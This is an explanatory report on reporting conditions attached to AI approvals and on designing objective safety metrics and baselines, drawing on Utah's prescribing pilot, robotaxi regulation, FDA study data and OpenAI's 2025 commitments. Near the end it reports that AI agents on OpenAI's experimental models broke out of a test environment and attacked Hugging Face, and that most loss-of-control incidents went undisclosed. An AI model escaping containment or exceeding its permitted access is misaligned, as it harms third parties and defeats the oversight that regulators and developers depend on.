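# Reporting conditions attached to AI approvals, and the metrics that make them verifiable

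## Approvals, agreements and the duty to report afterwards

A government agency can require regular reports on an AI product's performance as a condition of permitting it. Utah made such an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. For twelve months from October 2025, the company could offer the service only if it sent the state monthly reports that included how many renewal requests the AI had accepted and denied and how often physicians agreed with it.

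A *reporting condition* is a duty to supply specified information, and an approval, waiver or agreement depends on fulfilling it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the office respond to a missed obligation by asking for fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If Doctronic cannot produce a plan that satisfies the office, the agreement becomes void and the state's licensing division can return to its normal remedies.

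Drug regulators have long worked in a similar way. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often orders further trials of a drug after approving it, collects reports of adverse events, inspects production sites and can take the drug off the market.

### Why regulators ask for data after approval

Tests before approval are small. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, Doctronic told Utah's regulators that its system had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, which the company itself had reviewed. Five hundred cases are too few to rule out a rare harm. Even if the AI had made no dangerous mistakes, the true rate could have been as high as about 0.6% (when n independent trials produce no event, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/n).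 At that rate, 100,000 renewals would include about 600 dangerous mistakes.

The 500 cases also came from a different task, urgent care rather than prescription renewal. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the state's figures for the first five months of real use. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended, and in the other 9% they wanted more information, such as lab results. The 99.2% and 91% figures measure different things, so the gap between them is no evidence that the AI got worse. Utah needed a figure for renewals, though, and only the pilot could supply it.

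Use also changes after release. A system may perform differently when people take it into new settings or connect it to other tools, as Stein and Dunlop (2024) point out in *Safe beyond sale*, and some uses, such as interactions between two AI systems, are impossible to anticipate. On July 8, 2026, for example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, warned developers of a pattern of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police and other first responders. The cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares and traffic cones, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Developers can test how a car responds to a traffic cone on a track, but a pattern across many real emergencies emerges only when the cars are on real streets.

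After an update, an AI system's software may differ from the version a regulator reviewed, and an update can repair one fault while introducing another. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating whether a software fix to the company's robotaxis worked, because reports of the cars illegally passing stopped school buses continued. The investigation covers nearly 2,900 vehicles. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, raised a related worry about Utah's pilot, according to TechTarget. She said that once a health system has accepted an AI tool, the vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny that the original version faced.

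Approvals and reporting duties both respond to *information asymmetry*, in which one party knows more than the other. Drug approval is designed to narrow the gap. Carpenter and Ezell note that the regulator sees trial results on roughly the same schedule as the firm, though with less precision. Once an AI product is in use, the company receives the logs and most of the complaints, and a regulator sees them only if somebody shares them. Stein and Dunlop write that AI companies have declined to commit to sharing information voluntarily with public bodies, and that the companies' own knowledge is also partial. A developer may know what a user asked a chatbot but not what the user did with the answer. So it matters who reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favours a system that gathers incident reports from users as well as developers, partly to reduce the asymmetry between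 government and industry.

### Statutes, promises and tests

A general statutory duty can require the same information as a reporting condition, but it binds every company that fits the law's description, including those that never asked the government for anything. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents, as *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) sets out.

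The consequences for the company also differ. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law. According to the group's complaint, as reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, but had not done so for its latest releases. If the allegation is right, OpenAI may face a penalty, but it would not lose permission to release models, because it never needed permission. Doctronic, by contrast, could lose the legal basis of its service by failing to report.

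Statutes apply even to companies with no application pending, and they do not expire when a twelve-month pilot ends. But a legislature has to use the same wording for many products, while a regulator negotiating with a single company can ask for the exact figures relevant to that company's product.

A voluntary commitment is weaker than either, since the company can withdraw it. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features. The company then went into bankruptcy and planned to auction user data on December 1, 2026. Alaska's acting attorney general, Cori Mills, objected that a future buyer could reverse the restrictions, according to Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*. The restrictions did not involve reporting, but a new owner could just as easily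 drop a promise to publish safety data.

Carpenter and Ezell define *approval regulation* as a regime in which a firm must test a product before going ahead, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Reports made after approval inform the later decision about whether to keep the approval in place or widen what it allows.

A regulator's power to refuse approval also affects how companies behave after they are approved. A drug company earns more from its newest products than from its old ones, so even a profitable firm wants to keep the regulator's good opinion for its next application. AI companies that expect to apply again should have the same incentive. For instance, a company in Utah's programme can ask for up to two twelve-month extensions, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The incentive is much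 weaker for a company that needs only one approval.

### When a regulator can impose a condition

A regulator can attach a condition when a company needs something from it. For AI companies this has happened on four kinds of occasion.

Companies need a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers in driverless cars in California. Permit holders send the commission data every quarter, including the miles their cars have driven.

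A *regulatory sandbox* is a programme in which a government relaxes a rule for one company, for a limited time and under supervision. Utah's version is the *regulatory mitigation agreement*, the kind of contract Doctronic signed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it makes these agreements mainly to gather evidence, because a pilot helps the state decide whether and how to update the rule. A sandbox without reports would not serve that purpose.

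In July 2026 NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator, exempted the robotaxi maker Zoox from certain requirements in eight vehicle safety standards, including those on windshield wiping and rear visibility. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* explains that one condition lets the agency issue operating authorisations that it can update and expand as the technology matures. Expanding permission in steps gives the agency natural points to ask for data and gives the company a reason to supply it.

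**Clearance of a merger or restructuring.** OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have objected. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new corporation to publish a report at least once a year on progress towards its mission, and to make its senior members available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to certain major changes, such as a change of control. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware obtained advance notice of significant governance changes, along with commitments on the powers of OpenAI's safety committee.

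Neither state named a safety metric. OpenAI could meet the duty to report on its "mission" without publishing any figures on harm, and the California memorandum contains no duty to report incidents. In late September 2026, eleven months after signing the memorandum, the same attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of incidents involving its models, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The office may have needed a subpoena even if the quarterly meetings were working, because a meeting cannot compel answers. A clause requiring incident reports would have entitled the office to at least some of this information without an investigation.

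**A settlement or consent order** can impose reporting conditions on a company that wants to end an enforcement case. In 2024 the robotaxi company Cruise settled with NHTSA over its compliance with the agency's standing order on crash reporting, which already applied to the whole industry. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and accept at least two years of extra oversight. According to NHTSA's announcement, it had to report its miles, the number of vehicles in operation and whether they ran without a driver, and to summarise its software updates. Individual conditions can thus add to a general duty when a company has fallen short of it.

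### Which AI products need permission

As of December 2026, only some AI products in the United States need permission. Makers of AI medical devices go through the FDA. Robotaxi companies need state permits in places such as California, and a federal exemption if their vehicles do not meet the safety standards. Companies in Utah's sandbox need a signed agreement. The boundaries are not always clear. When Doctronic's pilot began, the FDA took no position on it and said the matter was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The director of Utah's AI office, however, said such systems might count as devices.

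No US law requires a company to get approval before releasing a *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some states require the largest developers to report, and bills in Congress would add an approval step. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to require safety testing and uniform incident reporting with public findings, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

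Whether approval would suit frontier models is disputed. A drug regulator knows that the product is a molecule, and usually knows where to look for damage (often the liver) and which statistical models fit the risk. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions, because the product is hard to define, many actors build and use it, and nobody can assign a probability to some of the harms. They suggest that better testing methods and experience with other AI rules could make approval feasible.

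If, as they argue, tests before release reveal less about a frontier model than trials reveal about a drug, evidence from actual use becomes more valuable. But without an approval, a regulator has no regular occasion to demand that evidence from a particular developer. It has to rely on statutes or wait until the developer needs something else from it, as OpenAI did in 2025.

### Safety metrics and deployment metrics

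Stein and Dunlop divide information about AI in use into three kinds: which businesses build on a model, how people use the resulting applications, and what harm follows. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses much the same division. For reporting conditions, two categories are enough: *safety metrics*, which record harm, errors or failed safeguards, and *deployment metrics*, which record how much people use a system, where they use it and who they are.

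A count of harmful events is hard to interpret without knowing how much the system was used. Driverless miles reported to the California Public Utilities Commission rose from about 138,000 in one early reporting period to more than two million in the three months to May 2024. Suppose, with invented crash numbers, that the cars had two crashes in the early period and ten in the later one. The count would have risen fivefold even though the rate fell from about 14.5 crashes per million miles to about 5. A regulator who saw only the crash count would worry even though the fleet was getting safer, while mileage alone would not show whether anyone had been hurt.

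Total use is not enough either, because some hazards arise only in certain places. A robotaxi can pass a stopped school bus only where school buses run. If a company moved its cars from night service downtown to morning service in the suburbs, violations per mile could rise even if the software stayed the same.

How much of the work the AI does alone also matters. About three months after Doctronic's service went live, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in a status note, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had heard of no serious safety incident from the company or the public. According to the same note, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a licensed practitioner had to authorise every prescription. The record therefore reflects the AI and its human reviewers together. It is weak evidence about what the AI would do unsupervised, just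 as a crash record compiled with safety drivers on board is weak evidence about cars running without them. NHTSA required Cruise to report which of its vehicles were running without a driver.

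## How a reporting condition is written and enforced

A reporting condition must specify what the company reports, when and to whom. It also needs a threshold for acting on the figures, a right to inspect the evidence behind them, penalties and an end point. If any of these is vague, a company can comply and still tell the regulator very little.

### The clauses of a condition

A company with a duty to report "significant safety problems" decides for itself which problems are significant. NHTSA's crash reporting order is harder to satisfy with a partial answer because it requires "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. A company that leaves out what its car did after the impact has filed an incomplete report, even if it thought those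 details unimportant.

Deadlines work only if they name a date, because a company that must report incidents "promptly" is never clearly late. Under NHTSA's order, Cruise had to file one report a day after a crash and filed another after ten days. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* explains that drug companies must send a status report within 60 days of the anniversary of a drug's approval. If a company reports only when something goes wrong, the absence of a report could mean that nothing happened or that the company never looked. Requiring a periodic report even when the count is zero makes failing to report a breach.

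The recipient of a report needs the power to act on it. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it agreed to give the chair of its nonprofit's safety committee all the safety information that the company's directors receive. The terms do not require OpenAI to send the same information to the attorneys general who negotiated them.

Without a threshold, a regulator that receives a bad figure must first negotiate over whether it is bad. The FDA avoids this for drug studies by setting dates in advance for the final protocol, the end of the study and the final report. A study that misses any of these dates counts as delayed. For most studies, the FDA keeps judging by the original schedule even after it accepts that the company needs more time, so companies can't avoid being marked as delayed by resetting the schedule themselves.

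A right of inspection lets the regulator compare a report with the records behind it. The FDA can inspect drug companies' data, processes and systems at will, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023). A regulator that can only ask questions depends on someone else, such as a victim or a former employee, to reveal a false answer.

Regulators should penalize false reports separately from bad results, or a company with bad figures may do better by hiding them. Suppose a company would lose $10 million by honestly reporting a bad figure, because the regulator would restrict its service. Suppose the regulator catches one false report in four, and a company it catches loses the $10 million and also pays a penalty. Hiding the figure is then cheaper on average unless the penalty exceeds $30 million. In general, the penalty has to exceed L(1 − d)/d, where L is the loss from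 reporting honestly and d is the chance of detection. If inspections raised the chance of detection to one in two, a penalty of just over $10 million would be enough, so a regulator that cannot impose large fines has more need to inspect.

The last clause sets when the duty ends, and a weak version lets the company declare that it has finished. A drug company has to keep reporting on a study until the FDA decides that the company has fulfilled the duty, or that the study is no longer feasible or useful. In the fiscal year ending September 2024, the agency closed 237 required studies. Companies had met the requirement in 156 of them, and the agency released companies from the other 81. It replaced 19 of those with revised requirements and dropped 62 because the study was no longer feasible or the drug had left the market.

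### The record of drug studies after approval

US drug regulation has the longest record of conditions like these. A *postmarketing requirement* is a study that a statute or regulation obliges a company to carry out after approval. A *postmarketing commitment* is a study that the company agrees to in writing although no law requires it. The FDA can impose a requirement for four purposes:

- to investigate a serious safety risk;
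- to test in children a drug that it has approved for adults;
- to confirm the benefit of a drug that it approved early on preliminary evidence (*accelerated approval*);
- to study a drug that it approved on animal data because human trials were unethical or infeasible.

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 gave the agency the power to demand safety studies. Before that, it mostly had to rely on companies' agreement. Under the act, a company that falls behind the original schedule for a required study, or stops reporting on it, breaks the law unless it can show good cause. The agency can then seek civil penalties.

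In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants a drug accelerated approval. Congress also gave the agency a faster procedure for withdrawing approval if the trial fails or the company neglects it. Companies must now report on these trials about every 180 days instead of once a year.

The FDA's figures for September 30, 2024 show how often companies had fallen behind:

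| Type of study | Open | Off schedule | Share off schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required: children | 620 | 252 | 41% |
| Required: safety risk | 885 | 218 | 25% |
| Required: accelerated approval | 113 | 19 | 17% |
| Required: animal data | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| All requirements | 1,636 | 489 | 30% |
| Commitments | 386 | 79 | 20% |

Companies kept to schedule more often when the study was voluntary, but most of the difference comes from the studies in children. Without them, 23% of required studies were off schedule, close to the 20% of voluntary ones. Companies may also volunteer for easier studies, so legal force may still help, but it has not been enough to keep companies on schedule.

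Six years after the end of fiscal year 2018, companies had fulfilled 35% of the 316 study requirements the FDA set that year and were behind on 24%. The agency had released them from another 20%. Most of the rest were on schedule or awaiting the agency's decision.

Some delays have innocent causes. Companies can struggle to enrol patients in a trial of a drug that is already on sale, because patients can get the drug from a doctor without risking a placebo. Approval can therefore make the promised evidence harder to collect. An AI product could have the same problem if every clinic in an area uses it, so that no local patients are left to form a comparison group.

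Of the 750 annual status reports due in fiscal year 2024, 66 arrived late and 101 did not arrive during the year. When a report is missing, the FDA classifies the study by the latest information it has, so a study could keep its "on schedule" label for a time after the company stops reporting on it.

Old obligations can also remain open for decades. When Congress passed the 2007 act, the FDA had a backlog of 1,636 earlier studies (coincidentally also the number of requirements open in 2024). The agency's drug centre was still tracking that backlog in December 2024, the cut-off for the FDA's seventeenth annual review of it.

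### Approving now and verifying later

Accelerated approval is the clearest case of a broader policy, which is to let a product into use on incomplete evidence and require the rest afterwards. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Some of the evidence that matters can come only from real use.
2. Waiting is costly, because people who would benefit from the product go without it.
3. The company will produce the missing evidence once the product is in use.
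4. If the evidence is bad or never arrives, the regulator will restrict or withdraw the product.

The need for evidence from real use is the least controversial of these, and it applies strongly to general-purpose AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that the FDA assesses devices in narrow contexts, so its methods could miss unexpected capabilities and risks that spread across an economy. The institute suggests heavier monitoring after release as one remedy, but it still wants regulators to approve the most capable models before release, which it sees as the most obvious point at which risks can proliferate.

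Critics of approving early doubt that companies will deliver and that regulators will act. A regulator has most leverage just before it says yes. Take an invented product that would earn $200 million a year, and a study with a one-in-five chance of forcing it off the market. If the regulator insists on the study before approval, each year of delay costs the company up to $200 million. If the study comes after approval, each year of delay is worth $40 million to the company on average, because it keeps selling a product that the study might have ended. (A good result has some value too, for example in marketing, so the incentive to delay is not always this strong.)

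This objection has support from Carpenter and Ezell, who argue that regulators' ability to write rules for testing depends heavily on their power to keep products off the market. Approval also changes who has to act. A company must persuade the agency before it can sell a drug, but an approved drug stays on sale unless the agency or the company withdraws it.

The drug figures are consistent with the objection but don't prove it. About 70% of required studies were on schedule, so most companies do continue their studies after approval. It is also unclear how many late studies would have been on time if approval had depended on them. Still, anyone who approves a product on the promise of later evidence should expect a sizeable share of that evidence to arrive late and some never to arrive.

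One way regulators can keep some leverage is **staged permission**, which holds back part of what the company wants. Utah's prescribing agreements, for example, reduce physicians' review of the AI step by step. This gives the company a reason to produce good evidence until it reaches the last stage, but does little if the company is content to stay where it is. Because more depends on each report, the company also has more reason to distort the figures. Regulators therefore need a stronger right of inspection than they would for a permission that never changes.

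Automatic expiry puts the burden back on the company. If a permission lapses after two years, as Zoox's exemption does, the regulator can end it by doing nothing. Renewal is the weak point, because thousands of people may rely on the service by then, and refusing an extension may look as drastic as a withdrawal. Extensions can also make the record less clear. Under its rules on children's studies, the FDA may extend a study's deadline and then treats the new date as the original one, so the study can still count as on schedule.

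A third option is to return the product to closer supervision, such as by putting a physician back in charge of each prescription or a safety driver back in each car. Regulators can threaten this more credibly than a ban because customers keep the service. It works only if the physicians and drivers are still available, so the condition should require the company to keep them available. The company must also still control the product. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants regulators to be able to make developers and hosting companies restrict or retire a harmful model, but nobody can recall every copy of a model that the public has already downloaded.

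The 2022 drug law suggests a simpler answer, making the company start the study before approval. An AI regulator could likewise refuse permission until the logging system works and an independent reviewer has access to it. The company could still neglect the reports, but it could no longer claim the system was not ready.

### Cruise and the October 2023 crash

Cruise gave a regulator an incomplete report while it still needed a permit. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. California's utilities commission had recently allowed the company to carry paying passengers, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

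The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA in a video call but did not mention the dragging. They tried to show a video of it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. That afternoon the company filed its one-day report, which also left out the dragging. It gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the written report, and its ten-day report did not correct the account either, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office.

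California's Department of Motor Vehicles acted first, suspending Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise then halted driverless operations across the country. A month after the crash, the company recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software (Chapman, *NHTSA*, Associated Press, 2024).

The federal penalties took about a year. On September 30, 2024, NHTSA announced the $1.5 million settlement and consent order, which also required Cruise to plan how it would comply better with the crash reporting order. In November, federal prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to impede or influence an investigation. Cruise admitted the offence and signed a *deferred prosecution agreement*, under which prosecutors hold back a charge while the company meets agreed terms. Cruise had to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, set up a safety compliance programme and send prosecutors annual reports.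 Prosecutors could go ahead with the charge if the company broke the terms at any point in the three-year agreement.

The wording of the reporting order helped the prosecution. The order required "post-crash details", so leaving out the dragging made the report incomplete on its face, and prosecutors did not have to argue that the dragging was important. A less specific order would have made Cruise's account easier to defend.

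Detection was also unusually easy because, within a day of the crash, NHTSA had a video from Cruise itself that contradicted the report. A regulator reading a company's summary of a million chatbot conversations has no comparable evidence unless it can inspect the logs.

The two federal penalties came to $2 million, while losing the permits stopped the service within weeks. State regulators said the cars endangered the public, and they might have suspended the permits even if every report had been complete, so the suspension doesn't establish that California punished the false report more severely than the federal government did. The case shows how quickly an agency can act when a company needs its permission to operate.

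### What OpenAI agreed to in 2025

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object to OpenAI's restructuring, which gave them a strong bargaining position before it took place. California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) presented the resulting concessions as ensuring that the company would prioritise safety. The main terms are in the memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with the company and in the Delaware Department of Justice's list of commitments. An outsider could show a breach of some terms much more easily than a breach of others.

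| Term | What would show a breach |
|---|---|
| Within a year, a second director of the nonprofit who does not also sit on the company's board | No such director by the deadline |
| A public report on the mission at least once a year | No report, though the terms do not say what it must contain |
| 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change of mission or certain other steps | A late notice, or one without all the material facts |
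| Advance notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority | A change without notice |
| Quarterly meetings with senior company staff, and half-yearly ones with a committee of the nonprofit's board | Staff or directors who are unavailable to meet |
| A safety committee that can halt the release of a model | Removal of the power, but not failure to use it |
| Directors who consider only the mission when deciding on safety | Evidence of the directors' actual reasons |
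| Continued measures to reduce risks to teenagers | Almost nothing short of abandoning them all |

The clause on board membership is the easiest to check. The attorneys general asked for two nonprofit directors without a seat on the company's board, and OpenAI met that requirement. It appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website run by critics of the restructuring. Nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards. The critics have a point that OpenAI did the minimum and missed the clause's purpose, but the attorneys general didn't ask for more than two such directors.

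The notice clause is also well drafted. A notice without all the required information does not count as filed, and the attorney general can hire experts to review the proposed transaction and charge reasonable costs to the nonprofit. These terms are much stronger than the memorandum's safety terms. The safety committee can halt a release even if the model falls within the company's own risk limits, but the memorandum does not require OpenAI to tell either state when the committee is considering this. The memorandum entitles the nonprofit to the staff and resources from the company that it reasonably needs for its mission, but it does not oblige the nonprofit to staff the committee properly, although *OpenAI Report Card* says it does.

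Some critics expected little of these powers from the start. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control illusory and said there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Annual figures on how often the committee delayed or changed a release would have tested that criticism.

One clause might have required OpenAI to disclose safety incidents. Before the regular meetings, the company must give California's attorney general "timely information about its operations". The attorney general could argue that a serious testing failure is part of the company's operations, but OpenAI could reply that the clause doesn't specify any events or set a deadline.

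The memorandum also provides few remedies. It sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court but sets no penalty for a breach. It has no expiry date, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. A member of the coalition EyesOnOpenAI has urged the attorney general to revisit it. The attorney general reserved all rights and decided not to object on the condition that OpenAI had given the office accurate information. If that information was false, the state may have grounds to reopen the matter, but the memorandum does not specify what would happen to the completed restructuring.

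Events in 2026 tested how much leverage the states still had. In July, about 700 AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days. California served a subpoena in September, and Delaware followed with its own (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

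California sued OpenAI on November 16. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to the department that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem and has engaged constructively with the department. It adds that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

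The state brought the case under its Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which apply even to companies that never signed an agreement with it. It is asking the court to stop the alleged practices, make the defendants surrender any profits from them, and impose civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court instead counted, for example, each customer OpenAI misled as a violation.

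## What makes a safety metric objective, and what a baseline adds

A safety metric depends on what gets counted, just as the penalty OpenAI faces in California depends partly on what the court counts as one violation. A metric is *objective* if two competent people who apply its definition to the same records get the same number. "Crashes in which an airbag went off" comes close to meeting this standard, but "serious crashes" does not, because careful readers could disagree about which crashes are serious.

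The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, ran into this problem when it compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. Until June 2025, NHTSA's crash reporting order covered almost any physical contact, but people seldom call the police about a scratched bumper. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read robotaxi companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 21.6%. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a written test for the same question and got 26.8%.

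A metric this loose could not settle a close comparison, but the IIHS study put Waymo's crash rate 68% below the human rate. If Waymo's count rose in proportion to Jang's higher figure, its rate would still be about 61% below.

### The parts of a metric specification

A *metric specification* is the written definition of a metric. It states which event to count, how severe the event must be, what measure of use to divide by, which products and places to include, what period to cover, which records to use, and how to handle incomplete records.

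Changing any part of a metric's definition can change the result. The first row below gives the main IIHS definition for Waymo's driverless cars from 2021 to 2024, and each of the other rows changes one part of it. The rates are calculated from the study's counts and Waymo's 50 million driverless miles.

| Part changed | What counts | Crashes | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Crashes a person would or might report to police | 64 | 1.28 |
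| Event | Every crash in the study | 372 | 7.45 |
| Event | Only crashes a person would clearly report | 25 | 0.50 |
| Severity | Only crashes with a known injury | 14 | 0.28 |
| Population | San Francisco only | 25 | 1.56 |
| Period | 2023 only | 16 | 1.75 |

Human drivers in the same cities had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo could therefore look 83% worse than human drivers or 88% better, depending only on which crashes count. The first comparison is unfair because it includes Waymo's minor crashes, while the police-reported human figure leaves most minor crashes out.

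The result also depends on how missing data are handled. Seven of the 64 crashes had an unknown level of injury. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 81% below the human rate if unknown cases are left out, and about 75% below if they are counted as injuries for both Waymo and human drivers.

A crash rate and its baseline have to count the same thing. On its safety website, Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet with 2.5 crashed vehicles per million miles would look worse than human drivers against the first number and better against the second. The second comparison is the right one because both rates count vehicles.

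The choice of source can matter even within a single report. NHTSA's crash form has fixed fields for injuries and airbags as well as a written description. Jang's model used only the descriptions, and it classified 17.9% of airbag crashes as too minor to report because their descriptions never mentioned the airbag. A specification should therefore name both the form and the field to use.

An objective metric can still measure the wrong thing. People can agree on how many crashes led to a tow, but a tow doesn't always mean the crash was severe, because a robotaxi company may tow a car with little damage that can no longer drive itself. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the driverless system's car needed a tow, and 159 in which the other party's vehicle did. When any tow made a crash count as severe, same-direction sideswipes made up 2.2 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of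 human ones. When only a tow of the other vehicle counted, their share of driverless crashes was about a third of the human share.

### What to compare the figure with

A regulator may know that a fleet has 1.28 crashes per million miles, but it needs a *baseline*, a reference value fixed in advance, to decide whether that rate is acceptable.

The easiest baseline to obtain is **the product's own earlier performance**. Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study fell by a third, from 1.75 in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. But those rates are based on only 16 and 47 crashes, and the 95% confidence interval for their ratio runs from about 0.38 to 1.18, so the fall could be due to chance. A large improvement also doesn't show that a product is safe, because its earlier performance may have been very poor.

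A change in the reporting rules can also make earlier and later counts hard to compare. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the level of damage at which companies must report a crash. Teoh and colleagues had judged 78% of the earlier crashes too minor for a police report, so a company's count could have dropped sharply that summer without any change in its cars.

**Human performance on the same task** shows whether the product is better than what it replaces. The comparison is misleading when people's mistakes go unrecorded, or when people do harder work than the machine does. Human performance may also be a low standard. In driving, for example, the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it does not make a car "safe".

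Some tasks have no event as clear as a crash. When an AI decides whether to renew a prescription, a regulator can measure how often it agrees with a physician, as Utah does, and use **agreement between human experts** as the baseline. If two physicians reviewing the same requests agree 92% of the time, an AI that agrees with them 91% of the time does about as well as a second physician.

This baseline misleads when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose physicians approve 95 of every 100 renewals and an AI approves all of them. It agrees with the physicians 95% of the time and catches none of the five requests they would have stopped. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

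κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here both observed and chance agreement are 95%, so kappa is zero. A regulator could also ask for the five cases to be reported separately, which would be easier to interpret. Neither method reveals a mistake the experts share.

A **comparison group** is a group of similar people or vehicles that do not use the product over the same period. It is most useful when some harm would happen anyway. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients given a painkiller already on sale, among whom about 16 liver problems were expected. The study added a control group of similar size because, without one, there would have been no way to tell whether 16 cases was too many.

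It is hard to find a comparison group that is similar enough. The campaign group Impact NYC reported that Waymo's cars had a higher rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths than New York's existing for-hire fleet. The newsletter writer Andrew Miller rejects that conclusion. Waymo's published driverless mileage includes none in New York, so Impact NYC compared drivers in New York with Waymo's cars in other cities.

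The earlier *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared robotaxis with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco only. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human benchmark, while Cruise's was much higher than the benchmark. A single crash rate for driverless cars as a group would have hidden that difference. The data were limited, however, because Waymo had driven only about a million miles and Cruise about 750,000.

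Finally, a regulator can set **a fixed legal threshold**, such as no more than 1% harmful errors. Companies then know the limit in advance, and nobody has to find a matching group. But the regulator must specify whether only the observed rate has to meet the limit or the evidence has to rule out a true rate above it. A company with three errors in 400 cases would pass the first test, with an observed rate of 0.75%, but fail the second because its true rate could be as high as about 2.2%.

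Fixed thresholds can also differ from place to place. During the IIHS study, drivers had to report crashes that caused $300 of damage in Arizona and $1,000 in California and Texas.

### How many cases are enough

The 3/n bound that applied to Doctronic's 500 urgent care cases comes from a short calculation. If the true rate of harm is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

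(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If no failures occur in n cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true failure rate is about 3/n. That bound is 1.2% for 250 cases and 0.24% for 1,250. A regulator that wants 99% confidence can replace the 3 with 4.6, which raises the bound for 250 cases to about 1.8%. The approximation suits samples of more than about 30.

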